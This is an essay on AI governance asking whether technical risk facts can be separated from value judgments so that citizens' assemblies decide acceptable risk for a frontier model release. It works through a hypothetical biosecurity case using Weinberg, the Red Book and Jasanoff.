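# Separating technical facts from value judgments about acceptable AI risk

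## The argument that citizens need not master machine learning

Decisions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) require both facts about what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and a value judgment about whether that harm is worth risking. Under one proposal in AI governance, specialists supply the facts and ordinary citizens decide how much risk society should accept. The stakes are highest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few people outside the companies that build these systems understand them in detail, and their failures could affect almost everyone.

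The usual forum for the citizens' part is a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers often pay members and provide childcare so that the group isn't limited to people with free time. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions*, such groups range from tens of members to thousands, and the more intensive ones can take more than forty hours of each member's time. Assemblies on AI have already met. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence that Zhang's research team ran, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 20 proposals from 40 citizens who met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

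In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a national regulator for permission to release a new frontier model. The developer expects the model to speed up medical research, but some specialists fear it could help a small group carry out a biological attack. Before deciding, the regulator convenes 100 randomly chosen citizens to advise it. It gives them a remit (the question or task an assembly formally receives) and a factual brief (a summary of evidence that experts prepare for citizens or decision-makers).

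A risk is the possibility that releasing a model leads to harm. A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of a harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. An acceptable risk is one that someone with authority, or those exposed, judge worth bearing given the alternatives. People accept a chance of death from surgery that they would never accept from a food colouring, and this is not inconsistent, because the alternatives differ. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a value judgment, a judgment about what is good, fair or worth a sacrifice, which neither the size of the risk nor any other evidence can settle alone.

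### The argument in four premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. A decision about AI risk has a factual part and an evaluative part.
2. It is possible to separate the two, so that specialists can state the facts without taking a position on the values.
3. Experts in machine learning have no special authority over the evaluative part.
4. Citizens can take the facts from experts, without being able to verify them on their own.

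If all four hold, the 100 citizens can decide how much risk to accept without learning how anyone trains a neural network.

Elementary decision theory expresses the same idea as a formula. Let B be the benefit of release, L the loss if the feared attack happens, and p the probability that release causes the attack. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should favour release when B is greater than p × L, that is, when p is less than B ÷ L. Experts supply p and describe the benefit and the loss in plain terms, and citizens then judge the ratio B ÷ L. If they judge the attack to be 10,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, the rule favours release when p is below 1 in 10,000. Many people would reject this rule because they want a wider margin against an irreversible disaster, but the size of that margin is also a value judgment that citizens could make.

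### How advocates put it

The argument answers an objection made by some people in the technology industry. Stilgoe (2024), in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said on American television in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe replies that the technology is too important to leave to technology companies. The four premises allow a narrower reply. Even if Schmidt was right about who can understand what is possible, it does not follow that the industry should say what is desirable. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, an account of a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes public deliberation, closes with the same distinction, saying that experts can say what is possible but the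 public has to deliberate about what is desirable. The philosopher John Dewey drew a similar line in the 1920s, in his dispute with the journalist Walter Lippmann. Dewey thought that inquiry was work for experts, and that most people needed only the ability to judge how the findings bore on their common concerns.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 post by Xiyue, applies the division to four tasks that a government might give an assembly. Xiyue argues that an assembly is very well suited to articulating values, including how much risk a society is prepared to bear, and that its slowness is an asset there. It is not suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because the work is urgent and specialised and because sharing the details with an assembly could create hazards. In an emergency, officials should choose the response, within limits that an assembly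 helped to set beforehand. Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately is also a natural job for citizens.

The division is sensible as a rough guide, though reviewing institutions is less purely evaluative than Xiyue makes it. Whether a regulator acted properly depends on what it knew and could have found out at the time, and citizens would have to learn that from specialists, some of whom may work for the institution under review. Xiyue's main example also fits the division poorly. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people. According to Ter-Minassian (2025) in *Democratizing AI Governance*, their remit was to find measures that would cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, with regard for social justice. They produced 149 proposals. They weighed fairness and burdens, but much of their work consisted of finding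 ways to meet a target that others had set before they met, and they did not decide how much climate risk France should run.

*AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (AI & Democracy Foundation, 2026) makes a more guarded version of the argument. It says that assemblies mostly make normative or political decisions, such as how to distribute benefits and burdens or how to proceed when goals conflict. In its full list of questions, the foundation contrasts these with technical ones, such as what options exist for reaching an outcome and what will happen after a given intervention. By that standard, the French convention spent months on a technical question. The foundation concedes that "it is not possible to completely disentangle the two" kinds of question.

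The concession is honest but covers less than it may seem to. The foundation reasons that decisions about technology affect who gains and who loses. That would be true even if the factual brief contained no value judgments, just as a neutral flood map affects house prices. A more troubling possibility is entanglement, the claim that value judgments cannot be fully removed from the factual part of a risk assessment, so that the experts' findings already contain some. The foundation proposes a remit that leans towards normative questions and a learning phase in which members can question experts. This does not address entanglement, because members are unlikely to ask about a value judgment if they do not know that a finding contains one.

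The division of labour looks most convincing when the trade-off fits in one sentence. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that designs citizens' juries, which are similar to citizens' assemblies but smaller, helped run two juries in Manchester and Coventry, England. The jurors considered four scenarios in which an AI system would make a decision, and said how much it mattered that people could understand the system's reasoning, even if that made the system less accurate. People can form a reasonable view on that without knowing any machine learning. But the jurors had to take it on trust that the trade-off was real, and for a system that could be both accurate and easy to explain, it would not have been.

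### Authority over values and trust in facts

Two different arguments support the premise that experts have no special authority over values. The first is that value judgments are only matters of taste, so nobody can be an expert in them. The second is that people can reason about values well or badly, but skill in machine learning does not make anyone better at it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam spent much of his later career attacking the first argument. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) argues that value judgments are open to reasons and can be warranted or unwarranted. Advocates of assemblies have reason to agree with him, because if values were only tastes, a quick opinion poll could replace forty hours of deliberation.

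The second route is enough for the argument, and it holds up against the usual counterexample. Ter-Minassian presents cases for both democratic governance and leadership by experts, and in the case for experts cites the Covid-19 lockdowns as a time when epidemiological expertise had to override public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but whether that was worth months of closed schools was a question outside epidemiology. Governments that followed the advice hurriedly answered that question themselves.

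Taking facts from experts is difficult, and Schmidt's remark has some force here. If only people in the industry can understand what is possible, then the facts come from companies with an interest in the answer. Chwalisz, arguing from the other side, also observes that a handful of private firms hold the knowledge oversight requires. The public seems aware of the problem. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over both the federal government and industry to deal with safeguards on AI. But independent experts with access are scarce. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, pledged to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that the developers engage these evaluators and define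 the risk thresholds they use.

Even when experts are independent, citizens may find it hard to take only the facts from them. Ter-Minassian reports that some members of the French convention felt experts were steering the discussion, particularly when the advice ran against what the citizens wanted. Their impression does not prove that the experts did so, but a member who suspects steering has no simple way to tell an unwelcome fact from an expert's preference.

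### Three claims about facts and values

Most of the difficulty lies in the premise that the factual and evaluative parts can be separated. This premise often combines three claims. The first is the conceptual claim that facts and values are different kinds of thing. The second is that someone can write down all the relevant evidence about a risk without relying on value judgments. The third is that a government can give the facts to one institution and the values to another, and each will keep to its own part. People who defend the conceptual claim often write as if this also established the other two.

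The conceptual claim is the safest, provided that it stays modest. Putnam contrasts a distinction with a dichotomy. An ordinary distinction has a limited range, and we expect some cases not to fit it. A dichotomy has to place every meaningful judgment in one of two categories, and its defenders draw large conclusions from the placement, such as that value judgments are beyond rational argument. His model is the older division between sentences that are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried") and sentences that observation can test. Both categories have clear cases, but the principles of physics depend partly on convention and partly on experiment, and it is pointless to insist that each belongs to one side. Putnam likewise accepts that ethical judgments can be distinguished from others, much as chemical judgments can, but denies that anything metaphysical follows.

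Putnam has two main reasons for rejecting the dichotomy between facts and values, and one matters more to the regulator than the other. The first is that scientists choose between theories partly by their coherence, simplicity and plausibility, which he counts as values because they concern what one ought to believe. He grants that these values serve different concerns from ethical ones. This does little damage to the division of labour between specialists and citizens, because most of the 100 citizens would be content to let specialists judge which explanation of a test result is simpler.

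Putnam's other reason bears more directly on the factual brief. Some words, which philosophers call thick concepts, describe and evaluate at once. Putnam's example is "cruel". A historian can use it to report how a monarch behaved, but nobody can call a man very cruel and also, without further explanation, a good man. A brief on a new model will be full of such words, including "harmful", "misuse" and "safe". A discussion of Putnam's book in Mises Wire attributes one reply to the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, that analysis can split the word into a description and an evaluation and so restore the distinction between fact and value. Putnam answered that nobody can say what the descriptive half of "cruel" is without using the word itself or a synonym. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also rejects the distinction but doubts that thick concepts show what is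 wrong with it.

The dispute is less pressing for someone drafting a brief than for philosophers, because the drafter can choose other words. Instead of calling the model dangerous, the drafter can write that it gave correct instructions for seven of ten steps in a laboratory procedure. This helps, but it moves the value judgment to an earlier point, when someone decided that those ten steps were worth testing and that the result was worth reporting.

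The claim about evidence can therefore be false even if the conceptual claim is true. Suppose the specialists test the model for two weeks, find nothing alarming and write that it offers no meaningful help to an attacker. Anyone can in principle separate fact from value here. The test results are facts, while the view that two weeks was long enough depends on how bad it would be to miss something compared with delaying a useful product. But the citizens receive only the specialists' one-sentence conclusion, which combines the two.

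The institutional claim can fail even where the evidence is clean, because of how the tasks are divided. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a body much like the one in the invented case. After a three-month briefing, 100 people chosen at random to represent the country would select three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. A government technical body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the candidates but not select among them. It would also, however, make sure that none of them posed "undue" risks. To call a risk undue is to judge it unacceptable, so the technical body would make a decision about acceptable risk before the citizens made any, even though the design is meant to leave that choice to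 them.

### Where the separation may fail

The regulator's case has four points where value judgments can enter work that looks technical, or where technical work can shape a judgment that looks like the citizens' own.

- **The choice of question.** A remit that asks only whether to permit release leaves out a delayed or restricted release, and its author has already judged which options and harms count, a kind of choice that Sheila Jasanoff's "technologies of humility" bring into the open.
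- **The reading of measurements.** Testers must decide how strong a result has to be before they report that the model could help an attacker, and in doing so they choose which mistake they would rather risk, a problem that philosophers call inductive risk.
- **The estimate of probability.** No run of past AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate p, so the figure rests heavily on specialists' judgment, under the conditions of high uncertainty and high stakes for which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised "post-normal science".
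- **The setting of the limit.** A regulator can enforce only a limit that somebody can measure, so specialists have to translate the citizens' view of lives and benefits into test results, and the translation may be stricter or laxer than the citizens meant.

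## Sorting questions into factual, evaluative and mixed

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, scientists and officials in the United States tried several ways of dividing decisions between specialists and everyone else, mostly decisions about radiation and toxic chemicals. Each time, they met questions that fitted neither group. The regulator can use their experience to sort its own questions into factual, evaluative and mixed, where the answer to a mixed question depends on both evidence and value judgments.

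### Questions of fact that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if scientists can state them in scientific language but cannot answer them. Partly because of such questions, he thought the usual picture of scientific advice was too simple. In that picture, a scientist says whether a supersonic airliner will cause additional skin cancer, and a politician decides whether to build it.

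Weinberg's main example was low-dose radiation. In high-dose experiments, about 30 roentgens of X-rays (roughly 30,000 millirems) doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies had accepted, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Confirming so small an increase would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level and 195 million at 60%. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect thirty times smaller takes about 900 times as many animals. Consistent with this, Weinberg estimated that a dose about thirty times higher would require about 10 million mice.

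Nobody could run the experiment, so anyone who wanted an answer had to assume how the effect changed with dose below the doses that scientists had tested. One assumption was that the effect is proportional to the dose. Weinberg also mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays varies with the square of the dose, which would make low doses much less harmful.

He found the same difficulty with very rare events. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by tracing how component failures might combine, and arrived at figures such as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. They could not prove they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To check the figure directly, they would have had to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, during which they could expect about one accident.

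Weinberg's category of trans-scientific questions is too broad to use for sorting as it stands. He defined them as questions of fact, but included the question of which fields of science deserve support, which he admitted is about what is valuable, not what is true. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The airliner illustrates the difference. Weinberg considered the link between sunlight and skin cancer settled, but thought the effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific. Chemists have since learned a great deal about how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. In a later essay published by the National Academies, Weinberg accepted that the boundary between science and trans-science is fuzzy and may move as science progresses.

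Weinberg gave scientists the job of saying where science ends, but his own evidence suggests they are reluctant to do it. In the dispute over low-level radiation between John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin and most other nuclear scientists, neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. Weinberg thought public involvement helped force the admission.

### A court for scientific facts

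The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed an institution to separate factual questions from evaluative ones in 1967, and a presidential advisory task force recommended an experiment with a "science court" in 1976. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) describes a court that would establish the state of scientific fact so that non-scientists could make informed decisions, but would not decide or recommend what the government should do.

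The procedure borrowed from a trial. Each side of a controversy would have a case manager, who would submit statements of scientific fact. Judges would check that the statements contained no value judgments. Statements the opposing case manager accepted would stand as fact, and the two sides would argue over the rest in public, with cross-examination. The judges would then publish the agreed facts and their opinions on the disputed statements, say where knowledge was insufficient, and suggest research.

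In the regulator's case, the developer's case manager might submit that the model gives no meaningful help to an attacker. The judges would reject this because of the word "meaningful". The manager could then submit that novices with the model completed no more steps of a laboratory procedure than novices with a search engine, and the judges could accept that. The new statement would be an improvement because an opponent could refute it. Mazur (1981) observed that experts in a controversy tend to state their positions defensively, leaving little room for refutation, and that lay people then struggle to sort out who is claiming what.

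Choosing a search engine as the comparison is still a value judgment, however, just as careful wording in a factual brief moves the value judgment without removing it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes a similar objection in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). She argues that people cannot debate the science independently of the policy it will serve, and she considers a court composed only of scientists elitist. She would still have disagreeing scientists argue their positions, but before citizens.

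The science court was meant to do more than find facts. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, describes it as a way to help decision-makers when experts disagree about the facts and how to interpret them properly. Cautious and bold scientists are most likely to differ on interpretation. Critics also called the scheme unworkable and feared it would hinder policymaking. The government never set up the court, so nobody knows how well its judges would have excluded value judgments.

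### Four steps and the gaps between them

Congress took up a related idea a few years later. Some reformers wanted to move the assessment of health risks out of the regulatory agencies, so that officials who wished to ban or permit a chemical could not influence the science. A committee examined the proposal in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book. In its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the committee divided the work into four steps:

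1. **Hazard identification.** Assessors determine whether a substance can cause a harm such as cancer at all.
2. **Dose-response assessment.** They work out how the frequency of the harm changes with the dose.
3. **Exposure assessment.** They estimate how much of the substance people encounter, for how long, and which people.
4. **Risk characterization.** They combine the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how often the harm will occur, and describe the uncertainty.

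Officials then use the result to compare possible regulations and choose one, which the committee calls risk management. This requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable. The scheme appears to separate facts from values completely, with the four steps on one side and risk management on the other.

The committee itself undermined that reading. It identified 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors must make a judgment because the data are missing or the theory is unsettled. For example, they must decide whether benign tumours should count as much as malignant ones, and whether one positive animal study is enough. At each point, assessors choose among several scientifically plausible answers, which the committee called inference options. The options differ in how cautious they are, so an assessor who picks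 one also picks a degree of caution, perhaps without meaning to.

The choice of model can matter a great deal. An earlier Academy report used three mathematical models to calculate the dose of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The "one-hit" model gave 0.03 parts per billion, the "multistage" model 0.04 and the "multihit" model 2.7. A regulator aiming for that level of risk would set a limit 90 times stricter under the one-hit model than under the multihit model.

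Experiments could not easily settle which model was right, because several fit the high-dose results about equally well and diverged only at the low doses that regulators cared about. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while agencies were often concerned with risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Biology ruled out some models, since most specialists could think of no mechanism that would produce their curves, but more than one remained.

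The National Academies committee described an assessor's choice in such cases as a mixture of fact, experience and "personal values that cannot be disentangled easily". The assessor may see the choice as informed scientific judgment, while an official may see it as a decision about how cautious the agency should be, and both can be right.

The committee proposed that agencies write general guidelines for choosing among inference options, which it called risk assessment policy. It did not recommend moving assessment out of the agencies, because a new organisation would face the same gaps in the data. An agency that chooses its assumptions in advance cannot so easily use cautious ones for the chemicals it wants to ban and lenient ones for the rest. The agency still makes a value judgment when it writes the guidelines, but it does so once and in public. A default is an assumption that an agency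 uses unless there is good evidence against it.

Officials and practitioners often drew a sharper line between risk assessment and risk management than the committee had. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said in 1983 that risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", as quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). No assessor could follow that instruction where evidence and consensus are lacking. Ten years after the Red Book, Warner North, a member of its committee, pointed out in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee had urged a conceptual distinction between assessment and management, not a separation. It had wanted assessors and managers to keep talking. North also observed that agencies rarely departed from their defaults, even when their guidelines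 allowed it.

### Repeated rounds of analysis and deliberation

By the 1990s, careful assessments were failing to end disputes. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, drawing on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known. Under another hypothesis, the same data imply that it is much less dangerous. The agency's 2,000-page document did not settle the matter, and both its authors and its critics said that much more research was needed to do so.

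The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report from another Research Council committee, used this case to argue that people would have needed more than an agreed answer. Most decisions that involve dioxin, such as whether to license an incinerator, also involve other chemicals and harms other than cancer. The committee wrote that an agency has to study the right questions as well as do the science correctly. In East Liverpool, Ohio, a decade of studies failed to win over local opponents of a hazardous waste incinerator. The public health department there distrusted the "theoretical assumptions" in the assessments and wanted decisions based on continuous monitoring of air, soil and crops. The dispute was partly about defaults, which the people who would live with the consequences had no part in choosing.

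The committee therefore gave up the idea that scientists finish their work and then hand a summary to decision-makers. It distinguished analysis, in which experts use rigorous and repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and try to persuade one another. People deliberate about what to analyse, then use the results in further deliberation, and can repeat the process several times. The National Academies committee would also have people choose assumptions through deliberation when data are insufficient.

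A search for a power station site in Florida shows how this can work. Starting in 1989, the Florida Power Corporation's staff and an outside environmental advisory group chose criteria and weights, and consultants used them to eliminate sites. The group then refined the criteria based on the results. After five rounds, the company had one preferred site and two alternatives. In another case, negotiators trying to limit the by-products of water disinfection found they knew too little about the quality of untreated water. They agreed on a provisional limit and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limit a few years later.

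The National Academies committee selected these examples itself and did not compare them with similar disputes that agencies handled in the old way. The method is also expensive. The committee recommended its most extensive form for only a small number of decisions, which it considered disproportionately important. The first release of a model that may help with biological attacks would be a strong candidate for that form.

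The committee insisted that no amount of analysis can show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so calculating it doesn't settle which is worse.

### A technical phase and a political phase

If citizens take part in every stage, it becomes harder to say who has the authority to answer which question. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and later work, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans address this problem by dividing a decision into a technical phase, which should be open only to people with relevant expertise, and a political phase, in which experts have no more say than anyone else.

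Collins and Evans open their technical phase to anyone with relevant expertise, with or without a degree. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive fallout led the British government to restrict sales of sheep from the Cumbrian hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that government scientists had neglected what the farmers knew about how their sheep grazed. Collins and Evans agree that the scientists should have listened, because the farmers were experts on hill sheep. Strong opinions about sheep would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, if the 100 citizens included one laboratory technician, the technician would be the only one of them qualified to correct the factual brief on how hard a procedure is.

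In *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), Wynne objected that Collins and Evans treat a public issue as a set of propositions that experts can find true or false. He argued that much of the dispute is about what the issue means and what people should be asking, and that officials have usually decided this before any phase begins. He also denied that the technical phase, once under way, is free of such judgments.

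In *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys* (2003) and later work, Collins and Evans accepted that choosing the question is political, but held that once someone has asked a technical question, some people are better placed than others to answer it. They conceded that nobody can remove every social influence from science, but argued that technical experts should still try to keep their political preferences out of their findings, just as judges should try to be impartial even though none succeeds completely.

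The reply is convincing for questions that evidence can answer, but weaker where assessors have to fill a gap with a default. An assessor who sincerely tries to be impartial must still choose between the one-hit and multihit models, and trying to be impartial gives no reason to prefer either. Such choices begin in the technical phase, but people in the political phase need to know about any that change the decision.

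### Three tests for a question

The regulator can sort a question by putting three tests to it before anyone writes the factual brief.

**Would better data settle it in time?** If specialists can describe a study that would answer the question, including its size, cost and duration, and the results would arrive before the decision, the regulator should commission it. If the study is easy to describe but impossible to run, like Weinberg's experiment with 8 billion mice, the question is still factual, but any answer will rest on an assumption. If no one can describe a relevant study, the question is probably about values or too vague to answer.

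A question contains a value judgment if two people who accept the same results and the same forecasts of what would happen if a model were released could still answer it differently without either making a mistake. They have to agree on the forecasts too, because two specialists with identical values can read the same test results and reach different probabilities. That disagreement is about inference, and a citizens' vote would not resolve it.

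**Is a default assumption filling a gap?** The specialists should list the assumptions they have made in place of measurements, then replace each with another that a competent colleague would defend. If the answer barely changes, they can keep the assumption and mention it in a note. If the decision reverses, citizens should see both versions. This limits how many assumptions citizens have to consider. For example, an assembly need not reopen the assumption that results in rats tell us something about people, because most toxicologists accept it.

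The next step with a mixed question is to try splitting it into a factual question and an evaluative one. It often helps to phrase the evaluative question with an "if". For example, citizens can say what they would want if safeguards failed once in a hundred attempts, and testers can measure how often the safeguards fail.

The specialists should not do the sorting alone, since Weinberg's example suggests they may not want to say where their knowledge ends. The regulator could ask a few specialists and a few citizens to sort the same list separately, and treat any question they sort differently as mixed until they have discussed it. Both groups may also need to sort the list again when new results arrive.

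### Eight questions from the regulator's case

Applied to the release decision, the tests give the following results.

| Question | Would better data settle it in time? | Could people who agree on the data still disagree? | Is a default filling a gap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of ten laboratory steps did the model describe correctly? | Yes, testers already have the data | No | No | Factual |
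| How much more often do novices complete the procedure with the model than with a search engine? | Yes, if there is time for a trial | No | Until the trial ends | Factual |
| Are medical benefits of a stated size worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a thousand people? | No | Yes | No | Evaluative |
| How severe would an attack be, on a scale of 1 to 10? | In part | Yes | Yes, about how the disease spreads | Mixed, and splits |
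| Are the model's safeguards good enough? | In part | Yes | Yes, about real attackers | Mixed, and splits |
| Should the developer delay release by six months to improve the safeguards? | In part | Yes | Yes, about competitors | Mixed, and splits with a remainder |
| Was two weeks of testing long enough? | In part | Yes | Yes, about what testers missed | Mixed, and resists |
| How likely is it that release causes an attack? | No | Only about inference | Yes | Factual in kind, but resists |

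The trial with novices would use a harmless substitute for a dangerous organism. If the regulator has no time for the trial, specialists will have to infer what people can do in a laboratory from the model's answers to test questions. That inference is a default, and the question is then much less straightforward than it looks in the table.

A severity score hides value judgments because it merges different harms into one number. Specialists can instead estimate deaths, lasting illness and economic damage separately, giving a range for each to reflect different assumptions about how a disease would spread. Citizens can then say how much weight each harm should get.

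The question about safeguards splits in much the same way. Testers can report how often skilled people get past the safeguards in, say, forty hours of trying, and citizens can say what failure rate they would tolerate in return for the benefits. The testers should add that real attackers may have more time or skill than the people they hired.

A six-month delay raises several factual questions. Engineers can estimate how much the safeguards would improve, and medical researchers can estimate how much work would start late. Whether the delay is worth it is a question for the citizens. The remaining question is whether a competitor would release a similar model in the meantime, in which case the delay might protect nobody. Specialists can say little with confidence about what a rival company's directors will decide. Weinberg counted predictions about particular people as trans-scientific, and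 gave the example of President Kennedy trying to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. The brief could describe one future in which the competitor releases its model and one in which it holds back, and the citizens could say whether they would want the delay in each.

The question about two weeks of testing is harder to split. The factual part is how likely another two weeks would be to reveal a danger, but the testers, much like Weinberg's engineers, would be estimating the chance of finding something they have not thought of. The regulator can do more about the value judgment in the decision to stop than about this estimate. Before testing starts, it can ask citizens how they would weigh a missed danger against a delay, and then tell the testers when they may stop.

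The probability of an attack is the most difficult of the eight questions. It is a question of fact, so citizens have no special authority to answer it, but no study could settle it before the decision. The answer may depend mostly on default assumptions, such as whether the main obstacle to an attack is knowing what to do or being able to do it in a laboratory. Suppose specialists put the probability at 1 in 1,000 if the main obstacle is knowledge and 1 in 100,000 if it is laboratory skill, and citizens, following the simple rule that weighs benefit against probability times loss, would accept anything below 1 in 10,000. The regulator should then refuse release if it assumes the main obstacle is knowledge and permit release if it assumes the obstacle is laboratory skill.

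The regulator may be able to avoid the choice if the technology can be made safer. Weinberg noted that the argument over radiation limits became much less important once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standard allowed. A developer that reliably removed the model's ability to help with dangerous biology could have a similar effect. If the developer cannot do so, the citizens have to say how the regulator should act when competent specialists defend both assumptions. To do that well, they would need to understand the assumptions and why the evidence does not decide between them, which is some of the technical learning that the division of labour was meant to spare them.

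## Deciding which questions are asked

All eight questions in the regulator's case concern the dangers and benefits of a single model. None covers who would profit from the model, who would be least able to cope with an attack, or who could withdraw the model once people were using it. The regulator left these matters off the list without ever judging them unimportant. Tests for sorting questions can't reveal the omission because they apply only to questions already on the list.

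Framing is the choice of which problem, options and harms to consider. It happens before specialists write the factual brief, often without anyone noticing they have made a decision.

### The case against relying on prediction

Jasanoff (2003) argues in *Technologies of Humility* that modern governments have put most of their ingenuity into methods of prediction, such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. She calls these "technologies of hubris" because governments use them to reassure the public and to keep control of technology even where uncertainty is high.

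Part of her criticism is that analysts concentrate on risks they can define well, which tend to be short-term, and that the skill of their work gives a false impression that they have considered everything. They also find it hard to absorb challenges to their own assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, have steadily refined their tests while still assuming that people encounter one chemical at a time. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the international chemical industry improved its internal accounting and the way it communicated risks. But it developed no new methods for assessing what can go wrong when a company moves a technology from one industrial culture to a very different one.

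Jasanoff also argues that prediction can pre-empt political discussion. Experts decide where objective analysis ends, and people whose objections don't fit the experts' terms struggle to be heard. Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, similarly complains that officials recast a public issue as a technical question about risk, then treat people who raise anything else as if they had misunderstood the science.

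A narrow remit can distort citizens' answers as well as limit them. Suppose one of the 100 citizens isn't especially afraid of a biological attack but objects to a single company having so much power. If the remit covers only the attack, the citizen's best way to object is to demand that the probability of an attack be extremely low. The regulator would then wrongly record that citizen as strongly averse to biological risk.

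Jasanoff's alternative is "technologies of humility", institutional habits of thought for dealing with what is unknown, ambiguous or beyond control. She wants them to complement prediction, so the regulator would still need its specialists' estimates. The four focal points of these technologies are framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

### Four questions for the regulator

Jasanoff argues that if a problem is framed badly, its solution will be flawed too. An agency that tests chemicals one at a time cannot learn what they do in combination, however good its laboratories are. Similarly, if the regulator's testers examine the new model alone, they will miss what an attacker could do by combining it with other models or with commercial laboratory services. Jasanoff's argument also raises the question of **what release is for, and whether another option would serve the same purpose**.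 If the purpose is to speed up medical research, a version that only accredited laboratories can use might achieve most of it.

When analysts assess vulnerability, they usually sort the people at risk into groups, such as children or the "maximally exposed", by physical and biological indicators. Jasanoff objects that this treats people as passive and leaves out history, place and social ties, all of which affect how well they recover. Citizens who read a factual brief forecasting a thousand deaths would learn little about a town with one small hospital, or about a community that distrusts the health service and might ignore its warnings. The regulator should therefore ask **who would be hurt, and what would make the harm worse for them**. Some of the 100 citizens may be able to answer from experience, and they would then contribute evidence as well as values, as the members of an "extended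 peer community" do in post-normal science.

On distribution, Jasanoff complains that governments often bring in ethics committees at the end of a process to reassure the public, and that "ethics" doesn't cover all the economic changes a technology brings. In 1998 a small American seed company patented a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would stop farmers from replanting seed from their harvest. When rumours spread that the agricultural company Monsanto would acquire the firm, an activist organisation campaigned on behalf of poor farmers until Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff reads the episode as the public assessing a technology that official processes had failed to hold to account. For the regulator, the question is **who gets the benefits and who bears the risk**. The developer and the hospitals that can afford its model may gain most, while an epidemic would also reach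 people who had never heard of the model.

Jasanoff points out that even a clear failure can have several explanations, and that people in power may see a different cause from the people they exclude. After Bhopal, for example, companies in the industry learned the lessons that fit what they already believed. The regulator should therefore ask **how anyone would find out that the decision was wrong, and who would interpret the signs**. If a year passes without an attack, the developer can say that its safeguards worked, and a critic can say that nobody competent tried. To have any chance of telling these explanations apart, the regulator would have to decide in advance which records of attempted misuse the developer must keep and who outside the company may read them.

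Jasanoff admits that her four concepts have "untested force". Her examples show that officials missed things, but not that randomly chosen citizens would have caught them. The people who stopped Monsanto were organised activists with a cause, allies and a talent for publicity.

### One model, two remits

The regulator could ask citizens, "What chance of catastrophe is acceptable?" This question takes development as given, so even citizens who answer with a very small number, or zero, are still setting the terms on which the developer may go ahead. The regulator could instead ask, "Who may build this, for whose benefit, and who can stop it?" Citizens could then consider whether this developer, or any private company, should be building the model.

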